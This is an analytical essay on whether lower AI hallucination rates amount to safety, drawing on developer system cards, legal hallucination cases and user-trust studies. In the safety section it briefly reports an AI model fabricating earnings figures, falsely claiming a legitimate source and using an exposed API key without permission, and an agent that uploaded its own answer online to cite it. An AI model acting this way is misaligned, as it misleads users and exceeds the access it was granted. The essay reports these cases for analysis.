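# Lower hallucination rates as a claim about AI safety

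## What counts as a hallucination, and what "safety" can mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text in response to written questions and requests. Much of this text is correct, but some is false, and the false parts tend to sound as fluent and assured as the true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The companies that develop the models measure how often they hallucinate, and often publish the results under the heading of safety. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs a public website of safety evaluations. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* listed the website's four sections: harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), hallucinations, and the weight a model gives to instructions from different sources.

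Putting factual errors on that list implies that a model that makes fewer of them is safer. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a hallucination, and even more on what "safety" means.

Many of the figures appear in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to report how they tested it, what risks they found and what safeguards they applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is more than 240 pages long, covers topics from biological weapons to coding skill, and relies mostly on tests that Anthropic ran itself.

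### Hallucinations about the world and about the input

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The word "plausible" excludes errors such as garbled spellings, which nobody would mistake for information. The paper adds that these falsehoods have little in common with human hallucinations, which are perceptual. Other researchers use the word for any output that has no basis in the model's training text or the prompt, even if it happens to be true. To cover both uses, a hallucination can be defined as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

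Kalai and colleagues used the first author's birthday as an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

Obscure personal facts bring out this behaviour because a model has few chances to learn them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so the model can learn the date only from that text, which may mention a minor figure's birthday once or never. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on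 at least 20% of birthdays. Their proof assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text has many, so the true rate may well be higher.

A wrong birthday and the invented citation are both *factual hallucinations*, false statements about the world. An *input hallucination* is a false statement about what the model was given or what it did. Anthropic tests for input hallucinations with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the prompts are requests to run code or read a file, which the model has no tool to do, and it fails if it makes up the output. Prompts in the other set refer to something missing, such as an attachment that wasn't included or an earlier conversation that never took place. A model that works properly asks for the missing item.

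Anthropic calls this second family "situational hallucinations", though its category is somewhat wider and also includes a model denying that it is an AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the narrower idea, listing a tendency to "hallucinate inputs" among the behaviours tested. Models can also make these errors when the input is present. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt.

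There is some reason to consider the figures for the two kinds separately. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave the smallest share of wrong answers among six Claude models on four tests of factual recall. But it did slightly worse than the model it replaced on the prompts with missing attachments and similar problems. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that a good factual score doesn't guarantee a good score on inputs.

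### Five replies to one question

Suppose someone asks a model without web access for the birthday of a little-known nineteenth-century chemist. The correct answer is 14 October, and the model might reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | On a test of factual recall | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| "14 October." | Correct | No sign of it |
| "3 March." | Error, and a factual hallucination | The reply alone does not settle it |
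| "Perhaps 3 March, but I'm not sure." | Error, if the grader looks only at the date | No, if the doubt is real |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | No, unless the model had the answer |
| "I looked it up in a biographical dictionary: 3 March." | Error, with an input hallucination on top | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of the word |

The unhedged answer "3 March" is the standard case of a hallucination, and it is hard to say whether it is dishonest. The model may have reproduced a wrong date from its training text, which would be an honest mistake. Or it may have had nothing to go on and supplied a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues compare this second case to a student bluffing in an exam, and they observe that bluffs are often oddly specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer. Both cases produce the same words, so telling them apart requires comparing the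 model's statement with other evidence of what the model has stored. A model that guesses will also sometimes give the right date, and a test that checks only dates gives that guess full credit.

The hedged reply is hard to grade. Its date is wrong, but the model did not present the date as fact, so by the definition above the reply is an error but not a hallucination. Anthropic sorts replies on its recall tests into correct answers, incorrect answers and acknowledgements that the model could not answer. A hedged guess could plausibly fall into either of the last two groups, depending on the *grader*, the person or (more often) the other language model that marks the replies.

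*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It counts as neither an error nor a correct answer. The user learns nothing about the chemist but is not misled. This matters for every published rate, because a model can make fewer errors either by learning more or by answering fewer questions.

The last reply gives a wrong date for the chemist and falsely claims that the model looked it up. If the date had been right, a recall test would have marked the reply correct, even though the claim about looking it up would still have been false. The model had the information it needed to avoid that claim, since no search had taken place, so "dishonest" is a fairer word for it than for the wrong date.

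Something close to this has happened with a real model. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that an OpenAI model couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

Developers classify such behaviour differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers factual errors in a chapter on hallucinations, but its most relevant test is in a section on deceiving users. The test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention the problem. Saachi Jain, an OpenAI team lead, had earlier described deception in GPT-5 as fabricating details about its reasoning or falsely claiming to have completed a task, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Touts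 Medical Benchmarks and Mental Health Guidelines*. Anthropic, by contrast, counts pretending to have run a tool as hallucination. The fifth reply could therefore raise one company's hallucination figures and another's deception figures.

*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, or the reverse. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in their technical version of the idea, a model with no knowledge can be perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over every possible output. For the chemist's birthday, that would mean giving each day of the year a chance of about 1 in 365. The model would go wrong only if it then picked one day and stated it flatly. Anthropic describes factual hallucination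 in a similar spirit, as "a knowledge-calibration problem".

### Three things called safety

The word "safety" covers at least three concerns in these documents, and they differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm.

In its most familiar sense, safety means protecting users from accidental harm, as when someone asks about a medicine, gets a confidently stated wrong dose, and takes it. This is partly what OpenAI is concerned with when it scores its models on HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely a model handles health questions. False statements are an obvious source of such harm, but a reply could also do damage without containing a factual error. OpenAI runs simulated conversations where this could happen, with users who are in mental distress or who grow emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

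*Misuse* is when a person deliberately tries to get the model to help them do harm. Safety then means that the model refuses or that another safeguard stops the attempt. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model can do). Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons or attacking public infrastructure. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for Mythos and limits access to people and organisations it has vetted. Resistance to misuse can therefore change a good deal while the model's knowledge stays the same.

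The remaining concern is *misalignment*, in which the model itself pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. This can occur without factual error, as another incident reported by Engadget shows. OpenAI had set an agent (a model that can carry out actions on a computer as well as write replies) to find the names of lakes above a certain size. It found the right ones and would have scored full marks on a test of factual accuracy. But the task also required a web citation, which the agent could not supply, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

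A single event can involve more than one of these. The model that invented the county earnings figures had first found an exposed API key, in effect a password for a piece of software, and used it without permission. Using the key was misalignment. If a user had relied on the made-up figures, there would have been accidental harm as well.

*Catastrophic* risk is a level of severity that either misuse or misalignment could reach, though people also speak of it as a separate kind of danger. For misuse, Anthropic assesses whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For misalignment, it considers an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and takes actions that make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separately rates the risk of catastrophic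 harm from misalignment as low. The same capability can be dangerous through either misuse or misalignment, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Both can also be minor, as with a clumsy scam e-mail, which is misuse, or the citation for the lakes, which was misalignment.

For the most severe risks, developers have written safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they track and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the framework required safeguards even on the company's internal use of it.

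A developer that announces a lower hallucination rate may therefore be making a safety claim about the user with the medicine, the would-be attacker, or the agent that oversteps its task. In which of these senses does a lower rate make a system safer?

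## Where developers report hallucination rates

Developers put hallucination rates in different parts of their reports. OpenAI used to list them under safety and now gives them their own chapter. Anthropic treats them as evidence about a model's honesty, while Google DeepMind and Meta have mostly treated them as a measure of model quality. A heading is weak evidence of what a company believes, because it can change when someone reorganises the document. The reasons developers give for the placement are more useful because they show which kind of safety, if any, the company has in mind.

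### OpenAI's evaluations hub and what became of it

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) is a website that lists hallucinations beside harmful content and jailbreaks. A system card describes a model at launch, whereas OpenAI wanted the hub to provide results "on an ongoing basis" and hoped it would make the safety performance of its systems easier to follow over time. OpenAI also said it used these evaluations internally as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment.

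Of the hub's four categories, only the hallucination tests check whether a model answers factual questions correctly. The other three test whether it follows a rule. It must stay within OpenAI's content policy, keep to that policy when someone tries a jailbreak, or follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. An online tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, makes the same distinction, and puts hallucinations under factuality and reliability rather than compliance with safety policy.

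The hub used two tests. SimpleQA consists of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA asks for public facts about people. eWeek reported that hallucination rates at launch ran from 41% to 86% on SimpleQA and from 13% to 52% on PersonQA, depending on the model. OpenAI defined the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", so it could be a share of all questions or only of those the model tried to answer. OpenAI also ran both tests without web browsing, which ChatGPT has on by default, so ChatGPT users might see quite different rates.

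OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, and it seems to have done so for a while. The tutorial mentions a set of tests called Production Benchmarks, which are missing from the May 2025 version of the hub and which OpenAI still called new that August. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) still linked to the hub in October.

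By May 2026, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a "deployment safety hub" instead, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas. This newer site, *Deployment safety*, is mainly a collection of system cards and addenda. OpenAI doesn't describe it as a replacement for the evaluations hub, but it serves a similar purpose in a different way.

The evaluations hub let readers compare several models on the same two tests. A system card compares a new model with a few earlier ones, on whatever tests OpenAI favours at the time. For hallucinations, those tests have shifted from short quiz questions towards real ChatGPT conversations, so readers can't combine results from successive cards to see whether hallucination rates are falling. OpenAI warns that changes in graders and datasets generally make its content-policy scores hard to compare across cards, and I see no reason why hallucinations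 would be an exception.

### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) still covers hallucinations in its safety chapter, "Observed Safety Challenges and Evaluations", between the sections on prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or e-mail for the model to find) and deception. At the start of the chapter, OpenAI explains that it compares each model with its predecessor "to understand the progression of safety". Taken literally, this means that a lower hallucination rate counts as progress in safety.

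In the introduction to the same card, however, OpenAI lists fewer hallucinations, better instruction following and less flattery of users as ways GPT-5 is more useful for real-world queries. It then discusses its new safety training method, which concerns disallowed content. The card thus presents fewer hallucinations as a product improvement in the introduction and as a safety result later, though they could be both.

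OpenAI had split up the big safety chapter by the following spring. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), chapter 3, "Safety", covers disallowed content, images and conversations about mental health. Chapter 6 covers only hallucinations and sits between chapters on health and bias.

The "Safety" chapter now covers only some of the safety topics in the document. Jailbreaks are under "Robustness", and biological weapons and cyberattacks are under "Preparedness". The placement of hallucinations outside the "Safety" chapter therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped regarding them as a safety matter.

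The separate chapters make it easier to see that the results can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but its score for keeping within policy on gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703. It also did significantly worse on sexual content, for which OpenAI added another safeguard outside the model. In the update described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the larger of two models had roughly 60% lower factual error rates but scored significantly worse on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, so the self-harm result may not carry over to practice, but someone who read only the hallucination chapter would have missed it.

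The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is the most informative about OpenAI's priorities. It opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch: cyber capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, two aspects of monitoring, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and responses to high-risk requests. Factual errors are not on this list, which OpenAI also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Hallucinations are again in their own chapter, now between health and alignment, where OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than the previous model.

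This omission is more informative than the chapter order. OpenAI left out a favourable result it had but included an unfavourable one (Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's). The simplest explanation is that OpenAI thought factual errors were less important to the safety of this launch than those seven things. That judgement concerns a model with unusually dangerous cyber capabilities and may not apply to a chatbot that mainly answers questions about tax and medicine.

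*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, one of OpenAI's less technical documents, is mostly about abusive material, people in distress and teenagers. But its diagram of OpenAI's safety work lists SimpleQA under "New Evaluations", alongside SWE-Lancer and MLE-Bench, which measure how well a model does freelance software jobs and machine-learning engineering. A higher score on MLE-Bench would not be a reason to call a model safer, and OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm. So a company can include a test in a safety document because it wants to monitor an ability, whether the score rises or falls.

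OpenAI's *Safety at every step*, a page for the general public, lists five areas in which the company works to protect people: child safety, private information, deep fakes, bias and elections. None of them covers a chatbot's accidental errors, such as a wrong date. The elections entry mentions disinformation, but that normally means falsehoods spread on purpose.

### Anthropic and other developers

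Anthropic's system cards cover hallucinations in the alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intended. The Claude Opus 4.8 card discusses them under honesty, in section 6.3.3, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does so in section 6.5. This is a stronger classification than OpenAI's because it places an error such as a wrong birthday in the same assessment as deception and sabotage, even though a model may get a birthday wrong only because it never learned the right one.

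By contrast, OpenAI's alignment chapter for Astra covers cases where a model misreports its own work, as in the test with the disabled search tool, while the hallucination chapter covers ordinary factual errors. OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-5. It wrote that earlier models "would hallucinate" when it disabled tools or removed the images from questions about images, but it scored the replies as deception. In the terms used here, these replies are input hallucinations, and OpenAI reported them in a different section from factual hallucinations.

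Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists hallucinations as a known limitation common to foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). It reports factual recall scores in the table of general benchmarks, alongside mathematics and coding, and not with the safety evaluations. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) similarly discusses hallucinations under "Factuality", in a series of sections on capabilities such as coding and tool use, and covers safety in a separate section. Meta's method was partly to train the model to decline questions it tended to get wrong, so even a developer that treats hallucination as a capability problem may reduce it by changing which questions the model answers.

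xAI divided the subject between two documents when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It announced lower hallucination rates in the product announcement, while the model card, which deals with risks, tested for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

| Developer and document | Date | Where hallucinations appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, evaluations hub | May 2025 | One of four categories of safety evaluation |
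| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Section 3.7, inside the chapter on safety challenges |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Chapter 6, between health and inclusivity; "Safety" is chapter 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update | August 2026 | Chapter 6, between health and preparedness; "Safety" is chapter 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Chapter 7, between health and alignment; absent from the safety overview |
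| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Section 6.3.3, under honesty in the alignment assessment |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Section 6.5, in the alignment assessment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Known limitations, with recall scores among general benchmarks |
| Meta, Llama 3 | July 2024 | "Factuality", among capabilities |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Product announcement; the model card tests deception |

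The rows for Google, Meta and xAI are older than most of the others, and all three companies have since released newer models. The table is better evidence of the several ways developers have classified the same problem than of what each company does today.

A missing hallucination rate in a safety document therefore means little, because the developer may report related results elsewhere. The safety sections give hallucination rates for Claude but not for Gemini, even though Google does publish scores for factual recall.

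### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's most specific reasons concern users. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it explained why it chose each of three sets of prompts. The first contains conversations that people had flagged for errors, and OpenAI says it chose them to focus on cases where factual problems "have harmed the user experience". The second contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where correct answers are "particularly critical to users". The third represents ordinary ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts.

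Harm to the user experience is less serious than harm to the user. Someone who gets the wrong release date for a film has had a bad experience but hasn't been harmed. The medical and financial questions are closer to safety in the everyday sense, because a person could fall ill or lose money by acting on a wrong answer. OpenAI makes this link more openly in its health chapters, where it presents HealthBench as partly a test of safety, but it doesn't describe factual accuracy in general as safety there.

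OpenAI also gave a technical reason for reducing hallucinations in GPT-5. Many software developers use the models through OpenAI's API without giving them web access, so OpenAI wanted the models to hallucinate less when answering from their training alone. This would be a sensible aim for any product, even if safety were not a concern.

In the Astra card, OpenAI makes a different case for testing deception. It argues that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and that such behaviour may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. Both reasons are about misalignment, and both could apply to a model whose mistakes do no immediate damage. OpenAI offers no equivalent argument in the hallucination chapter. Extending the argument to ordinary factual errors would require showing that wrong dates and invented citations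 also make a model harder to supervise, which might be true where people rely on the model's reports.

Developers may also report hallucination rates to improve their reputations. Tom's Guide presented OpenAI's evaluations hub as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously. OpenAI said it wanted to communicate more proactively about safety and support transparency across the field. These explanations could both be true, since a company under criticism has good reason to become more transparent. But no statement from OpenAI supports the inference that it included hallucinations in particular to improve its reputation.

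The commercial incentive is easier to document. OpenAI advertised fewer hallucinations as one of the ways GPT-5 was more useful, and customers prefer accurate answers. But this doesn't show that OpenAI put the figures in safety documents to help sales. The overview for Astra doesn't repeat them, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if sales were the main purpose.

The companies themselves seem to see hallucination as a shared safety concern. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and called the exercise a safety evaluation. In its account of the results, OpenAI discussed hallucinations immediately before scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It also mentioned its efforts to reduce hallucinations further while keeping the model's responses useful, which matters because a model could also avoid errors by declining to answer.

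### Official lists of risks

Like developers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats hallucination as a risk worth tracking. It includes the risk in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. NIST calls it "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model said earlier, so it includes some input hallucinations as well as factual ones. One of NIST's examples is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

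Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, is one of twelve risks in the profile. The others include help with chemical and biological weapons, environmental impacts and infringement of intellectual property. Because the list is this broad, the inclusion of hallucination shows that it can do harm and that organisations should manage it, but not that it is a safety problem in any narrower sense.

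The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It classes fabricated information as a malfunction, specifically a reliability failure, along with faulty computer code and misleading advice. The other kind of malfunction is loss of control over AI systems. The report therefore treats false statements as a safety issue, but it discusses reliability separately from loss of control, and progress on one wouldn't automatically count as progress on the other.

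The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, gives hallucination a more indirect role. Its safety and security chapter requires makers of the most powerful models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists hallucination separately, with discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, among model tendencies that might contribute to a systemic risk. A developer following the code should therefore ask whether hallucinations make another harm worse, such as an accident during a dangerous task. A lower hallucination rate alone would not settle any of the four assessments.

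All three documents give developers a legitimate reason to publish hallucination rates in a safety report, whether or not models with lower rates are safer overall.

### Publishing a figure and claiming that a model is safer

Much of the disagreement about these figures comes from failing to distinguish between publishing a hallucination rate in a safety document and claiming that a model is safer because its rate has fallen. The second is a causal claim, while a developer that only publishes the rate commits itself to little more than the view that the number is relevant.

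In 2023, OpenAI came close to claiming that greater factual accuracy made GPT-4 safer. On the model's product page, it said it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", and that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual responses. The natural reading is that both figures are evidence of greater safety. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which OpenAI published a few weeks later, has a section headed "Improving factual accuracy" alongside sections on protecting children and respecting privacy.

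OpenAI's later wording is more cautious. The hub's phrase "safety performance" and the GPT-5 card's "progression of safety" cover hallucinations only as part of a larger group of results. By 2026 OpenAI was using a different word, "factuality", to describe the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant and the GPT-5.6 update. When it calls Astra "significantly safer", it is referring to how the model responds to challenging requests in higher-risk situations.

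That wording leaves the causal claim undefended. The medical, legal and financial questions are the most promising place to start defending it, because OpenAI has at least said who could be harmed by a wrong answer to them.

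## The argument that fewer errors mean less harm to users

The strongest case for calling factual accuracy a safety property concerns the people who rely on a model's answers. It has four premises:

1. People act on what a model tells them.
2. Some wrong answers injure them, or somebody else, when they do.
3. A model that makes fewer errors on its developer's tests also makes fewer in ordinary use.
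4. People don't respond to a better model by checking it so much less that more errors get past them than before.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept that a lower hallucination rate means less harm, as long as people use the model about as much as before and the remaining errors are no more dangerous than those eliminated. The premise about tests depends on how well a developer's prompts represent real conversations. The premise about checking is harder to defend because it concerns what users do, which a developer can't establish by testing the model alone.

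### People who acted on wrong answers

Courts are a good place to look for harm from hallucinations because judges write down what went wrong. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

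That figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in legal work. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He lists legal decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated content and doesn't try to track every fake citation, so the number of affected filings is probably higher.

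Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Recorded fines totalled more than $1.15 million. About 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, many of whom can't afford a lawyer and may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent.

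Most people who filed hallucinated material had used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But specialised legal tools, which search for documents before they answer, also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put these tools' hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. Newer versions may have lower rates.

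A hallucination can harm people other than the one who asked the question. In Mississippi, a law clerk used an AI tool to draft a court order that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist and attributed statements to fictitious people, and both sides had to argue over it. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), an appeals court threw out the judge's preliminary injunction in the case in October 2026 and ordered a different judge to take over.

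The evidence of harm is patchier outside the courts. *where ai hallucinations are actually hurting people legal medical electoral* (2026), a set of informal notes, describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy and gave it to a grieving customer, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. The notes also mention hallucinations in software that transcribes medical consultations. A summary of a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation report on home.social's *#aihallucinations* describes an Ontario audit that found incorrect and incomplete information produced by AI note-taking tools intended for doctors. The errors came to light while the province was choosing which systems to buy. The audit did not find that patients had been injured, though a wrong note could lead to a wrong prescription.

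Some people do act on wrong answers and suffer for it, but it is unclear how often. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The argument can still hold if such cases are rare, since it only requires that some wrong answers do harm, but the size of any safety gain depends on how many do.

### Tests of health answers

In medicine, developers mostly test the quality of a model's answers and don't measure what happens to patients. HealthBench scores each reply against a list of criteria. Its variants include Hard, which is more difficult, and Consensus. HealthBench Professional is a related test that covers the ways clinicians use a model. Scores on all of them go up to 100, and higher is better.

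Long replies have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with replies that averaged 3,185 characters, which costs it about 3.5 points and leaves 64.7. These are the adjusted scores for two recent models and the ones they followed:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
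|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI published the Astra scores on 22 September 2026 to correct earlier ones from a run it had misconfigured. It also thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models mean little, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

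A HealthBench reply with no false statements can still lose points by leaving out something the rubric requires, such as advice to see a doctor. A score of 64.7 therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the replies were dangerous, or even wrong. Because HealthBench counts omissions and a hallucination rate doesn't, HealthBench is a broader test of patient safety, but a worse test of whether fewer false statements make patients safer.

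The two measures can also improve by different amounts. GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement in factual accuracy was particularly clear on OpenAI's difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Yet its HealthBench score rose by only 1.8 points, and its Consensus score hardly changed. Its HealthBench Professional score rose by 5.5 points, but most of that gain reversed a decline since GPT-5.1 Instant, which had scored 37.6. These results are compatible because the prompts were different, but they suggest that a large fall in false claims needn't bring an equally large improvement in health advice.

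### How less checking could cancel the gain

All these tests stop at the model's reply. Whether a wrong reply hurts anyone depends partly on whether the user checks it first.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 10% of which are wrong. If users check a random half and catch every error in the answers they check, they miss 50 of the 100 errors. Now suppose a better model gets only 6% wrong, and users come to trust it and check only a tenth of its answers. They catch 6 of the 60 errors and miss 54. The error rate has fallen by 40%, but users miss slightly more errors than before.

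The number of errors that pass is:

answers × error rate × (1 − share checked)

This formula shows how far checking has to fall before the gain disappears. With an error rate of 6%, users break even when they check one answer in six, because five-sixths of the 60 errors, or 50, then pass. If they still checked a fifth of the answers, 48 errors would pass and the better model would be slightly safer. The better model is therefore less safe in this illustration only if checking falls steeply, from half of all answers to less than a sixth.

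Some improvements are large enough that users would be no worse off even if they stopped checking altogether. If the new model got 5% wrong rather than 6%, at most 50 errors could pass, which is no more than before. People who never checked can't check any less, so for them the number of errors that pass falls from 100 to 60. Some people who represent themselves in court may well be in this group, so a lower rate may do the most good for those least able to protect themselves.

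Users also save effort. In the illustration, they do 400 fewer checks but miss four more errors. Many people would accept that trade for film trivia, but few would for drug doses. In either case, users would have gained convenience from the improvement, not safety.

### Do people check less when a model is better?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. "At least some of the time" could mean every other answer or one in fifty, and people may overstate how careful they are.

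Experiments are more informative, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the conversations that built up the model's track record, the researchers had instructed it to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group.

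When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate model 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. This strongly supports the premise that people act on what a model tells them. In another experiment, participants trusted the models more than they trusted human advisers (83% to 65%).

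The result partly supports and partly undermines the premise about checking. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. A model that makes fewer visible errors gives them less of that evidence, so they may remain too trusting. But people who get no feedback can't tell a good model from a bad one, so they have no reason to check the good one less and would get the full benefit of the reduction in errors. The experiment also compared models that were always right with models that were always wrong. Few users would notice a smaller change, such as a drop in the error rate from 10% to 6%, or from five errors to three in every 50 answers.

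Users who have seen no improvement in a system might still read that it hallucinates less. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had merely described as more accurate. Publishing a lower hallucination rate could therefore be enough to make these users check answers less.

Other studies look at checking more directly, and several suggest that people check less as their trust rises. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. As described there, the study compares having AI with not having it, so it offers little evidence about replacing one model with a better one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) is more relevant because it looked at agents that carry out multi-step tasks and found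 that users were content to confirm the work less often when accuracy was high.

Visible errors may also protect people from hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no obvious failure. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, people using a model that fails less often will have fewer reminders to look closely, and will find its remaining errors harder to catch. Even right after a visible failure, participants missed half the hidden defects, so it is too optimistic to assume that every check exposes an error.

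Developers have some control over this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that, when a model gave no sign of its uncertainty, people checked its wrong answers no more often than its correct ones. This fits the illustration's assumption of random checking. When the researchers showed an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. At that rate, about 29 of the better model's 60 errors would pass instead of 54. Marking uncertainty piece by piece through the text made no significant difference.

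Explanations can make users worse at catching errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about a document were true. Those who also saw a model's explanation relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting errors than people who had only the document. Showing relevant passages from the document instead made them rely on the answers less. Users of two products with the same model and hallucination rate could therefore miss quite different numbers of errors.

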